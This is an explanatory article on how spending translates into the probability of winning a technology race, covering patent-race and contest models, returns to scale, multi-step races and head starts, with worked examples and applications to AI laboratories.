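# How Investment Affects Who Reaches a Technology First

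## What does a forecast of a technology race's winner say?

In a technology race, several firms, laboratories or governments work towards the same technical achievement, and the first to reach it gets an extra reward. A forecast of the winner assigns a probability to each competitor and to the possibility that nobody succeeds. Resources are an obvious starting point because outsiders can often see a competitor's budget when they cannot see its progress. Economists have studied the link between spending and finishing first since the late 1970s. They initially focused on patents, and newer research applies their tools to companies developing artificial intelligence.

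### Races, milestones and contenders

In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) describes firms that invest in research and development (R&D) to make a discovery before anyone else. The winner takes a prize, often a patent, and the rest get nothing or a smaller prize. The prize makes this a race, because firms can work on the same problem for years without racing if the second to solve it earns as much as the first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that the payoff in a race typically jumps at the moment of discovery, even though a patent does not generally prevent imitation.

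A race's milestone is the achievement that ends it, and a milestone needs a stated test. Observers can agree on whether a vaccine has cut malaria cases by 90% over two years in a trial of 10,000 children, but they may disagree on what counts as "a cure for malaria". Milestones in AI are often less precise. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race that starts with an AI system able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. That endpoint is precise enough for a mathematical model in which capability is an index from 0 to 1. But settling a bet on it would require choosing the domains and tests, and those choices could lead to disputes over who was first.

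A contender is anyone with a chance of reaching the milestone first. The forecaster chooses whether to treat laboratories or countries, for example, as the contenders, and this choice can greatly change the forecast. Suppose three laboratories in one country and a fourth in another each have a one-in-four chance. Each laboratory will probably lose, but the first country has a 75% chance of winning. A careful list also includes an entry for a contender nobody has noticed yet.

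### The date, the winner and the lead

It is easy to confuse forecasts of when anyone will reach the milestone, who will reach it first, and how far ahead the winner will be. A hypothetical example shows the difference. Laboratories A and B both want to build a battery cell that passes a fixed test of energy storage and durability. A spends $200 million a year and B spends $100 million. Both make and test candidate materials. For now, we assume that the number of tests is proportional to spending, so A runs 200 tests a month and B runs 100.

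Suppose first that A and B work down the same published list of candidates in the same order, and that exactly one candidate will pass. Nobody knows where on the list it is. If it is number 2,400, A finds it after one year and B would need two. If it is number 24,000, A needs ten years and B would need twenty. A forecaster can therefore be certain that A will win and have almost no idea when. A's lead is as uncertain as the date. If B carries on and copies nothing, the lead is one year in the first case and ten in the second.

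In a different case, both laboratories have finished the chemistry and are waiting for a furnace, which one supplier will deliver to each of them on the same day in March 2028. Each will then need four to eight weeks, depending on delays that money can't shorten. The forecaster now knows the date to within a month, but each laboratory is equally likely to win, even though A has twice the budget. A crowded field can also make the date easier to predict than the winner. Among fifty equal laboratories, one may well get lucky soon, but each has only a 2% chance of being first.

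News can change the forecast of a technology's arrival date without changing the forecast of the winner. If A outspends B by two to one and both double their budgets, the technology should arrive sooner, but A still outspends B by two to one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In that model, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival forward, whereas a firm improves its own chance of being first by choosing more speed. A report that a whole industry has doubled its spending therefore provides evidence about the date, but hardly any about the winner.

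Conversely, a small shift in one contender's arrival date can decide who wins. Gan calculates that if an AI laboratory halves the share of its computing capacity ("compute") devoted to making models more capable, from 50% to 25%, it arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so the slower laboratory has more of it for the later stages. Four months is a modest correction to a rough forecast of when the technology will exist, but in a race without luck, an otherwise identical rival that stayed at 50% would always win.

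Most practical questions about winners have a deadline, so they combine the two forecasts. Say there is an 80% chance that A or B passes the battery test by the end of 2032, and that A has a two-thirds chance of being first if either does. Then the probability of winning by the deadline is 53% for A and 27% for B, with a 20% chance that nobody wins. If bad news about the chemistry cuts the 80% to 50%, A's figure falls to 33%, even though nobody has learned anything about A in particular. A probability that "A wins" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is conditional on somebody winning. Multiplying the two probabilities in this way assumes that A's chance of being first is the same whether the test is passed early or late. If A's backers would give up after three years and B's would not, a late win is more likely to be B's.

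The importance of a lead depends largely on what happens after the milestone. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) treats a first-mover advantage in AI as a temporary lead and examines when it would become self-reinforcing. He tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Across thousands of simulated combinations of assumptions, some leads fade as technology spreads and others grow into extreme dominance. A forecaster can therefore predict the winner correctly and still badly misjudge the value of winning.

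### What counts as investment

In forecasting a race, investment means the resources that a contender devotes to reaching the milestone. Published figures seldom measure exactly that. For example, the AI developer Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The amount raised would therefore be a very inaccurate measure of the company's effort to date.

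Spending figures need the same care. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for July to September 2026. The company also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges tied to a programme that matches employees' donations, which does not fund research. Its filing discloses commitments to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about fifty times the quarter's expenses, but the company will use most of that capacity later.

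Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that nearly $10 billion of the quarter's spending went on compute and infrastructure. Even that figure is too broad, since the same kind of chip can serve paying customers or train the next model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, splits the company's 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. On those figures, research compute was about 42% of expenses. Some of the staff costs also belong to research, but the breakdown does not separate them.

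Money also helps a developer reach a milestone only after it has been spent on physical inputs, and the amount it buys varies. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Two developers with equal budgets may therefore end up with different numbers of chips. Counting the chips each company owns would not show how many it can use, because companies also rent capacity to each other. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI.

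A forecaster who counted only the compute used in a model's final training run would miss most of the investment. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A company at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, has many plausible directions open to it and must pay for experiments to learn which ones work.

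Cash in hand affects how long a contender can keep going, and commitments affect its future capacity. But the measures are not interchangeable, and a ratio between two contenders means little if one figure is money raised and the other is money spent. For laboratories A and B, "twice as much" always refers to annual spending on the race itself.

### Why two thirds of the spending is not a two-thirds chance

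A accounts for two thirds of the money that the two laboratories spend. Under one particular set of assumptions, this gives A a two-thirds chance of winning. Suppose that every test has the same small chance of success, however many have failed before. A runs two thirds of all the tests, so it has a two-thirds chance of getting the first success.

The same budgets give a different answer if the laboratories search differently. A was certain to win when both worked down one list in the same order. Suppose instead that each goes through the same finite list in its own random order, never repeating a test. A finishes the list when B is halfway through. Half the time, the winning candidate is in the second half of B's order, so A finds it first. The rest of the time, the two are equally likely to find it first. A's overall chance of winning is therefore three quarters.

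All of this assumes that twice the money buys twice the progress. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) assume that money buys compute, compute produces performance, and each developer's probability of winning is its share of the total performance. They model performance as a power of compute, and one of their illustrations uses the square root. Doubling compute then multiplies performance by only 1.41, and A's chance of winning drops to 59%.

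The same two-thirds share of spending has now given A a 59%, 67%, 75% and 100% chance of winning, all on the assumption that the laboratories use money equally well. Jensen and colleagues allow developers to differ in how much performance they get from the same compute, which could make B the favourite. B could also be the favourite if it had a few years of earlier work that doesn't appear in current budgets. Forecasting the winner from spending shares therefore requires specifying how the search works, how quickly extra money loses its effect and where each contender starts.

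### Where the models came from

The first formal models were developed to study whether having more competitors in a market makes research faster. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) had each firm make a single decision about how much to invest. In Loury's model, each firm's completion date was random, investing more made an early date more likely, and the firm with the earliest date won. Races of this type are memoryless, meaning that past work does not change the present chance of success, as when A and B run tests that all have the same odds of success.

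Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in 1983 that a memoryless race is not really a race, since "no firm can ever pull ahead". They and other economists, including Harris and Vickers, built the other family of models, cumulative races, in which progress builds up and one contender can be ahead of another, as when A and B work down a list. The contender who is ahead may still lose. In one of the 1983 models, a late entrant can never overtake an early one in experience so long as both keep working, but it may make the discovery first by luck. Doraszelski later combined both families in a single model, in which a firm's chance of success depends on its current effort and its accumulated knowledge. If accumulated knowledge has no effect, the model reduces to the memoryless race.

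Contest theory, the second source, is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend effort on a prize only one of them can have, as in lobbying or litigation. Its main tool is the contest success function, a formula that converts the contenders' efforts directly into probabilities of winning. The simplest versions, such as the one Jensen and colleagues use, leave out time, so they can forecast who wins without forecasting when. A patent-race model in the style of Loury forecasts both. Gan includes time by applying a contest success function to the dates at which laboratories arrive.

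Models of competition in AI draw on both traditions, but many of them focus on danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, shows how wanting to finish first can lead developers to cut back on safety. Each developer in their model decides only once. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms change speed at any moment as they watch each other's progress, and ask when the firms would slow down voluntarily.

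A model built to explain how hard firms race may include very little about which firm wins. In Gan's baseline, three laboratories have the same technology and compute, so each has a one-third chance of winning when all make the same choice. Doraszelski's two firms can differ at the outset only in what they already know. To say anything about named contenders, a forecaster has to add unequal budgets to models like these, along with an estimate, based on outside evidence, of what an extra dollar buys.

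## How does a spending advantage become a probability of finishing first?

Suppose every battery test at laboratories A and B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. A spends $200 million a year on 2,400 tests and B spends $100 million on 1,200, so A can expect 0.24 successes per year of searching and B can expect 0.12. These are their arrival rates. An arrival rate, which economists usually call a hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a contender succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet.

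### A race between constant rates

An arrival rate of 0.24 a year gives A a 21% chance of succeeding within a year. The chance is below 24% because 0.24 is the average number of tests that would pass in a year, and occasionally two would pass in the same year. A's chance of still searching after t years is exp(−0.24t), where exp is the exponential function, and B's is exp(−0.12t). If the two searches are independent, the chance that neither has succeeded is the product, exp(−0.36t).

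Now take any single day. A wins on that day if nobody has succeeded before it and one of A's tests passes. B wins on that day if nobody has succeeded before it and one of B's tests passes. The chance that nobody has succeeded yet is the same in both calculations, so A is always twice as likely as B to win on that day. Adding up all the days gives A a two-thirds chance of winning the race. Adding up only the days before a deadline gives the chance that A has won by then. For any number of contenders, if hᵢ is contender i's rate and H is the sum of all the rates:

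Chance that i wins by time T = (hᵢ / H) × (1 − exp(−HT))

The first factor is i's share of the total rate, and the second is the chance that anyone has finished. For A and B, that chance is 30% after one year, 66% after three and 97% after ten. A's chance of having won is therefore 20%, 44% and 65% at those dates, and B's is half that.

The average length of the race is 1/H, or 2.8 years. If a third laboratory the size of B joins, the average falls to 2.1 years and A's chance of winning falls from two thirds to one half. A works at the same speed as before, but it now runs only half of the tests.

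### Paying once or paying until the end

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, derived this formula for a race in which each firm pays a single sum at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same title, instead assumed that each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost until one of them succeeds.

The formula for the winner is the same in both models, but "spending" means a lump sum in Loury's and an amount per year in Lee and Wilde's. A and B spend by the year, as in Lee and Wilde's model. A can expect to spend about $560 million in total, but the actual amount depends on how long the race happens to last. If neither has finished after ten years, A will have spent $2 billion and will still have a two-thirds chance of winning.

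The payment rule also changes how firms respond to competition. In Loury's model each firm invests less when it has more rivals, whereas in Lee and Wilde's each invests more. Most later patent-race models use running costs. For example, firms in Hunt (2001), *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, compete in an endless series of races and keep their research effort constant during each race.

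### The returns exponent

So far, twice the money has bought twice the arrival rate. A more flexible assumption is that a contender spending x has the rate

h(x) = a·x^λ

The returns exponent, λ, is the power to which spending is raised. If λ is 1, doubling the budget doubles the rate, and if λ is 2, it multiplies the rate by four. The square root in Jensen and colleagues' illustration corresponds to a λ of 0.5. The constant a measures how productive research is in the field as a whole. Putting this rate into the formula and removing the deadline gives

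Chance that i finishes first = xᵢ^λ / (x₁^λ + x₂^λ + … + xₙ^λ)

The constant a has cancelled out, so a better microscope that doubles everyone's productivity changes only the date.

This is the contest success function that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study rivals who spend money to win a favour from the government. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) calls the resulting model arguably the most popular in the study of contests. When λ = 1, the function works like a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. Other fields have their own names for λ, including the technology parameter and the elasticity (*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, 2025).

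Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, established the link between Tullock's contests and patent races. The two games give each firm exactly the same chance of winning, but *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains that the firms' payoffs match only when the firms are patient. An impatient firm values an early win more than a late one, but Tullock's contest doesn't include the timing of the win.

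If one of two contenders spends twice as much as the other, the larger spender wins 58.6% of the time when λ is 0.5, 66.7% when λ is 1, and 80% when λ is 2. The table gives the chances for five contenders with unequal budgets.

| Share of spending | Chance of winning, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29.8% | 40% | 58.2% |
| 25% | 23.6% | 25% | 22.7% |
| 20% | 21.1% | 20% | 14.5% |
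| 10% | 14.9% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 5% | 0.9% |

The exponent λ matters most for the leader and the smallest contender. Between the first column and the last, the leader's chance nearly doubles and the smallest contender's falls by more than 90%. The second-largest contender's chance is about 23% to 25% in all three cases, so even a large error in λ could have little effect on its forecast.

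The exponent also determines how much a contender must spend to become a near-certain winner. To have a 90% chance against one rival, it must spend three times as much if λ is 2, nine times if λ is 1, and 81 times if λ is 0.5. The largest spender always wins when λ is very high, and budgets make no difference when λ is zero.

Tullock's formula also fits some contests in which the best entry wins rather than the first. Drugov and colleagues describe a model by Fullerton and McAfee (1999) in which each contender draws a number of ideas at random from the same pool and the best idea wins. If A draws 200 ideas and B draws 100, A has the best idea two thirds of the time. A minimum standard, like a deadline, makes it possible that nobody wins. The Netflix Prize of 2006, for example, required an algorithm at least 10% more accurate than the company's own. If each idea has a 1% chance of meeting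 the standard, at least one of the 300 will meet it 95% of the time, and A's chance of winning is 63%.

### What makes the exponent high or low

Duplicated work lowers λ. When a laboratory doubles its staff, the new team may repeat some of the old team's experiments or try the ideas that the old team ranked lowest. Scarce talent also lowers λ, because if only a few hundred people can do the work, a larger budget mostly bids up their pay. If the number of researchers grows as spending to the power 0.8, and the arrival rate grows as the number of researchers to the power 0.6, then λ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

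Economies of scale raise λ. A laboratory may need a particle accelerator or a very large computer before it can run any useful experiment, in which case halving its budget cuts its chance of success by much more than half. In Loury's model, the arrival rate can rise more than proportionally with spending at first, but it eventually rises less than proportionally. No single exponent describes such a curve, so a value of λ is best read as an approximation for budgets of a particular size.

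*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) builds diminishing returns into the cost of effort. In its numerical examples, the arrival rate is proportional to effort, but the cost rises with the square of effort. Doubling the arrival rate therefore takes four times the spending, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0.5.

Theory alone does not determine whether λ is above or below 1. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms can break even only if they spend enough that extra spending has a less than proportional effect, so λ is below 1 at the budgets they choose. In Loury's model, λ is above 1 if returns increase at first and new firms keep entering until profits disappear, because each firm then ends up too small to be fully efficient. The two models differ only in when firms pay. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about λ, such as the patent data in a later section.

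A forecaster should also check what an exponent measures before borrowing it from another model. Gan assumes that an AI laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace, which is an exponent of 0.5. That exponent applies to the speed of progress along a fixed path. A laboratory with twice its rival's compute would move 1.41 times as fast, so if they start level and luck plays no part, it always arrives first. If 1.41 is instead the ratio of their arrival rates, the laboratory has a 59% chance of arriving first.

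### One large project or two small ones

When λ is below 1, a contender can improve its chances by dividing its budget between two independent projects, because each project gets half the money but has more than half the original rate. With λ = 0.5, each project has 71% of the original rate, so the two together have 1.41 times the original rate.

If A splits its $200 million into two laboratories of $100 million each, there are three equal laboratories in the race and A owns two of them. Its chance of winning is then two thirds, or 66.7%, whatever the value of λ. Splitting therefore raises A's chance from 58.6% if λ is 0.5, makes no difference if λ is 1, and lowers it from 80% if λ is 2.

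Taken literally, an exponent below 1 implies that A should keep splitting its budget indefinitely, since a hundred tiny laboratories would have ten times the rate of one large one. In practice, each new project has fixed costs, so the firms in Hunt's model must pay to set up a laboratory before they can race. The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent, but two teams that read the same papers and share a manager will probably run many of the same tests.

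When the contenders are countries, the forecaster should apply the formula at the level where research decisions are made, then add up the probabilities for each country. Suppose one country has two laboratories spending $100 million each and another has a single laboratory spending $200 million. The formula gives each country an even chance if it is applied to national totals, but applying it to each laboratory gives the first country a 59% chance if λ is 0.5 and a 33% chance if λ is 2.

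### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between budgets. A contender spending $200 million against $100 million has the same chance as one spending $2 billion against $1 billion. The other common type of formula depends on the difference. For two contenders it is

Chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (A's level − B's level)))

where k sets how much a given gap matters. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives an even chance when the gap is zero. Hirshleifer compared it with the ratio formula in 1989.

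Suppose k is set so that a gap of $100 million gives odds of two to one. Both formulas then give A a 67% chance at current budgets (with λ = 1 in the ratio formula). If A and B both double their budgets, A's chance stays at 67% under the ratio formula but rises to 80% under the difference formula, because the gap has grown to $200 million. If each instead receives an extra $1 billion, A's chance stays at 67% under the difference formula but falls to 52% under the ratio formula. General inflation would gradually make A a near-certain winner under the difference formula unless the forecaster kept adjusting k, so the ratio formula is usually the safer choice for budgets.

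Differences make more sense for quantities such as dates, where a three-month lead means the same in 2027 as in 2037. Gan applies a logistic formula to arrival dates and sets the equivalent of k at 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then has a 55% chance of winning commercial leadership. That figure is of limited use in forecasting because the first laboratory to arrive may not become the commercial leader, and because Gan chose 0.075 to make laboratories in the model put half their compute into research, rather than estimating it from past winners.

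*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability of winning from the difference in capability between two states, divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. A capability gap of 0.1 on the paper's scale gives the leading state a 73% chance of winning when uncertainty is 0.1 and a 62% chance when it is 0.2. If the states are level and one pauses while the other races, the paused state still has an 18% chance at the lower uncertainty. Under Tullock's formula, a contender that spends nothing has no chance. Which formula is more realistic depends on whether a pause stops all useful work and on what the contender had achieved before it.

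Tullock's formula is the logistic formula applied to the logarithm of spending, with λ in place of k. A forecaster with data on past contests can therefore estimate λ with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, using the logarithm of the budget ratio to predict who won.

A contest formula can give each firm's share of a prize as well as its probability of winning the whole prize. In the leading example of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the formula gives each AI firm's share of a continuing flow of profit. A result of 60% there means that a firm receives 60% of the profit, not that it has a 60% chance of receiving all of it.

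### Estimating the overall rate when nobody has succeeded

Budgets and λ determine how the chance of success divides among the contenders. A forecast with a deadline also needs the total rate, H. The battery example assumed that one test in 10,000 would pass, but for a technology that nobody has built, there are no past successes from which to estimate a pass rate.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, addressed this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He started with Laplace's rule for estimating an unknown chance from repeated trials, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success under this rule. AI research is generally considered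 to have begun in 1956. Counting each year from then to 2020 as a failed trial gives a 1-in-66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson considered this much too high, because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year. He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. He added a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v/(v/p + n). In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), p is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10.

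Davidson's central value for p was 1 in 300 a year. With one virtual success, that gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then redefined a trial as a 1% increase in research input. The central estimate was 8% when he measured input by the total years researchers had worked on AI, and 15% when he measured it by the computing power behind the largest AI system. These estimates were higher because he expected both inputs to grow quickly, so each year would contain more trials. They date from 2021, and he deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI. The method is still useful for other technologies because it connects the date a technology arrives to research effort.

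Suppose that total past spending on the battery problem has grown tenfold since serious work began. That is 231 successive increases of 1%, each counted as a failed trial. If p was 1 in 100 and v is 1, the next increase has a 1-in-331 chance of success. If A and B add 50% to the total over the next three years, they make about 41 more trials, with an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. If they double the total instead, the chance is 17.5%. With λ = 1, A's chance of winning within three years is two thirds of the chance of success under each plan, or 7% on the slower plan and 12% on the faster one.

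The answer depends heavily on p, the first-trial probability, which is a judgement. Lowering p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the 11% to 3%. Davidson also found that this input mattered most. But uncertainty about p affects only the date, because a harder problem slows both laboratories.

Defining trials as percentage increases in total spending makes the estimated chance of success per year fall even when the annual budget is constant. A field that spends the same amount every year adds 10% to its total in its eleventh year but only 5% in its twenty-first, so it makes about half as many trials in the later year.

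### When the winner and the date are independent

In the race with constant rates, A is twice as likely as B to win on any given day, so the date the race ends provides no information about who won. A forecaster can therefore estimate the probabilities of the winner and the date separately and multiply them. This holds even if the rates change over time, as long as they change in the same proportion.

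If only one contender's rate changes, the forecaster has to treat each period separately. Suppose A plans to double its budget after two years. There is a 51% chance that the race ends before then, in which case A wins two thirds of the time. If the race is still going, A wins 80% of the time, so its overall chance is 73%. Doraszelski shows that firms in a race without a final date have no reason to change their effort as time passes, whereas effort does vary in an earlier model by Reinganum that has a fixed end. A known deadline is therefore one reason to doubt that budgets will stay constant. Firms may also choose between steady research and a gamble that will succeed soon or not at all. *Distributional Competition* (2026) analyses a patent race in which each firm chooses the probability of a breakthrough at each possible date, as well as the probability of never succeeding. Two firms with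 the same overall chance of success can then have very different chances of being first.

Loury also assumes that the firms' completion dates are independent. A shortage of laboratory equipment that slows everyone equally would violate this assumption without changing who is likely to win, but other connections between the firms do change their odds. When A and B worked down the same list in the same order, A always won, because B only repeated tests that A had already done. If B can copy A's results, B's chances improve.

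The race in this model is also memoryless, so past work gives no one a head start. That assumption is reasonable for a blind search through a huge number of materials, but much less so for building a rocket, where each solved problem brings the launch closer.

The assumption that both sides are equally skilled is easy to drop from the formula but hard to check in practice. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) includes a version of Tullock's formula with an extra weight for each side's built-in advantage. If B gets twice as much from every dollar, A's two-to-one lead in spending gives it only an even chance when λ is 1. Usually, though, the forecaster doesn't know which side is better. If either laboratory is equally likely to be twice as productive as the other, A's chance is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%. If the difference could be tenfold, the average falls to 56%. Uncertainty about skill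 therefore moves a forecast towards even odds, but only by a lot when the possible differences in skill are large compared with the gap in spending.

Records of past races can test whether the winner is independent of the finishing date. If the two are independent, then among many races in which one side outspent the other by about the same ratio, the bigger spender should win the short ones as often as the long ones. If it doesn't, the direction of the difference is a clue to why independence failed. For example, when each laboratory works through a finite list of candidates in its own random order, A's remaining list shrinks faster than B's, so A's advantage grows with time. A wins two thirds of the races that end almost immediately, three quarters of those that end when it is halfway through its list, and nearly all of those that end when it has only a few candidates left.

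Hidden differences in skill produce the opposite pattern. In the example where either laboratory may be twice as productive, A wins two thirds of the races that end almost immediately but only about half of the very long ones. This is because a race is more likely to last if A is the less productive laboratory. Both effects could occur in the same set of races and cancel out, so equal proportions in short and long races are weaker evidence for the simple model than unequal proportions are against it.

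## How much is a head start worth?

In a memoryless race, a head start is worth nothing. But in many kinds of work, progress accumulates. A laboratory with a working prototype is closer to a product than one with only a design, even if neither has anything to sell yet.

### From one breakthrough to several steps

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) adds progress to the memoryless race by splitting it into two equally difficult phases, such as research and then development. The first firm to complete both wins. The model extends to any number of steps, n. Each laboratory must complete all n steps, and it completes each one at a rate proportional to its spending.

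At any moment, A and B are then in a memoryless race to finish their current steps. The probability that A finishes its step first is p, where p is A's share of the spending. This probability is the same after each completed step, whoever completed it.

By the time A and B have completed 2n − 1 steps between them, one of them must have at least n, and the other must have fewer. So imagine that they always carry on to that point, even if somebody has already won. A has won the race if at least n of those 2n − 1 steps are A's:

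Chance that A wins = the sum, for k from n to 2n − 1, of C(2n − 1, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(2n − 1 − k)

Here C(2n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the steps are A's. In 1654, Pierre de Fermat used the same method of adding imaginary rounds to work out how two gamblers should divide the stakes of an interrupted game.

When A spends twice as much as its rival and the race has three steps, A wins if it gets at least three of the first five completions. It gets all five 13.2% of the time, exactly four 32.9% of the time and exactly three 32.9% of the time, so it wins 79.0% of races. A wins 66.7% of races with one step, 74.1% with two and 93.5% with ten.

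A's advantage grows with the number of steps because luck averages out. Suppose the whole project would take A five years on average and B ten. If it is a single step, A's finishing time has a standard deviation of five years and B's of ten, so B often finishes first. If it is ten steps that would each take A six months on average, lucky steps tend to offset unlucky ones, and the standard deviations fall to 1.6 and 3.2 years. The standard deviation is the average total time divided by the square root of n, the number of steps.

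With diminishing returns, extra steps still raise A's chance of winning, but by less. If λ is 0.5 at every step, A's chance is 58.6% in a one-step race and 77.7% in a ten-step race. The effect of extra steps makes it harder to estimate λ from records of who won. A ten-step race with λ = 1 gives A the same chance as Tullock's formula with λ at about 3.9, so a forecaster who fitted that formula to such races would wrongly conclude that research had very large economies of scale.

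The forecaster has to estimate n, and the spread in the lengths of similar past projects is a better guide than the number of stages in a project plan. If a plan lists ten stages, but nine take a week each and the last takes five years, the race is nearly memoryless. If the standard deviation of the past projects' lengths was about a third of their average, they behaved like projects with nine equal steps. That estimate of n will be too low if some of the projects were harder than others, because the extra variation would have affected every contender alike.

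### Trading a lead against a budget

The calculation barely changes if B, the poorer laboratory, has a head start. If A still needs 10 steps and B needs only 7, the race must be over after 16 more completions, and A wins if it gets at least 10 of them. The table gives A's chance of winning a ten-step race for different budgets and head starts, with λ = 1.

| Steps B has already done | A spends the same as B | A spends twice as much | A spends four times as much |
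|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 93.5% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 73.7% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 47.6% | 87.0% |
| 7 | 1.9% | 18.1% | 55.8% |

With twice B's budget, A is still a clear favourite when B has done three steps. The race is about even when B has done five, because A then has twice as much work left as B and works twice as fast. As a rule of thumb, the race is close to even when the ratio of A's speed to B's equals the ratio of A's remaining work to B's. Against a three-step head start, A therefore needs about 10/7, or 1.4, times B's budget for an even chance. Diminishing returns make leads more expensive to overcome. If λ is 0.5, A must spend four times as much as B to work twice as fast and so offset a five-step lead.

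The same lead is worth more near the finish. When B leads by three steps, A has a 73.7% chance of winning if A has ten steps to go and B has seven, but only 35.1% if A has five to go and B has two. With equal budgets, a contender one step from the finish beats a rival two steps away 75% of the time, because the rival has to complete two steps in a row. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, calculated that the leader wins about 80% of the time from the same position in a model where firms choose their own effort, because the leader works harder than the follower.

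Steps are a convenient unit for measuring a head start only if they are about equally hard. In Gan's scenario, AI systems speed up AI research, so a laboratory at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway along the capability index and only 3 more to reach the end. A rival that is just starting when the leader is halfway is 15 months behind. A forecaster who assumed equal steps would expect the leader to need another 15 months to finish.

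Measuring a head start in money avoids that problem. In *Strategic Acquisitions and Investments in a Duopoly Patent Race under Uncertainty*, Kyle and Meng describe each firm's position by its expected cost to completion. Each dollar a firm spends lowers this cost by a dollar on average, though random setbacks can raise it and lucky results can cut it further. A large firm with $600 million of work left and a budget of $200 million a year and a small firm with $300 million left and $100 million a year are therefore both three years from finishing, on average. However, outsiders can often estimate a firm's budget but seldom its cost to completion.

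A head start can also be knowledge that raises the chance of success without completing any identifiable step. Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory that grows bacteria, where existing cultures may soon produce a discovery even if the laboratory starts no new ones. In his model, the arrival rate is the sum of a term for current effort and a term for the stock of past work, which can shrink as experienced staff leave. Suppose A's current effort gives it a rate of 0.24 a year, while B's gives it 0.12 and its earlier work adds another 0.12, so both start with the same rate. If both keep learning in proportion to their effort, A's stock grows faster, so B's chance of winning relative to A's is highest at the start.

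Laboratory experiments confirm that people who start ahead usually finish ahead, but they do not isolate the value of the lead. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), randomly paired players chose no, low or high effort in each period, and the first to accumulate enough knowledge won a prize. Players who began ahead won most often and those who began behind won least often, whether the target was near or far. Players who were behind also invested less than those who were ahead, so some of the leaders' success came from their rivals' lower effort.

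### Difficulty that everyone shares

So far, each contender's luck has been independent, so a delay at A has no connection with a delay at B. But much of the uncertainty about new technology is shared. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985), a study of a single firm, distinguishes between uncertainty about how much progress a project requires and uncertainty about how much progress a given outlay will produce. In a race, the progress required is often the same for everyone, while each contender has its own luck in making progress.

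Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are in a race where progress involves no luck. B has five units of progress and adds one a year, while A has none and adds two a year, so they draw level after five years, at ten units. Nobody knows how many units the milestone requires. If it requires 8, B arrives after three years and A after four. If it requires 16, A arrives after eight years and B after eleven. B wins if the milestone requires fewer than ten units, so a forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance of that should give B a 40% chance of winning. If they had started level, A would have been certain to win, however hard the problem.

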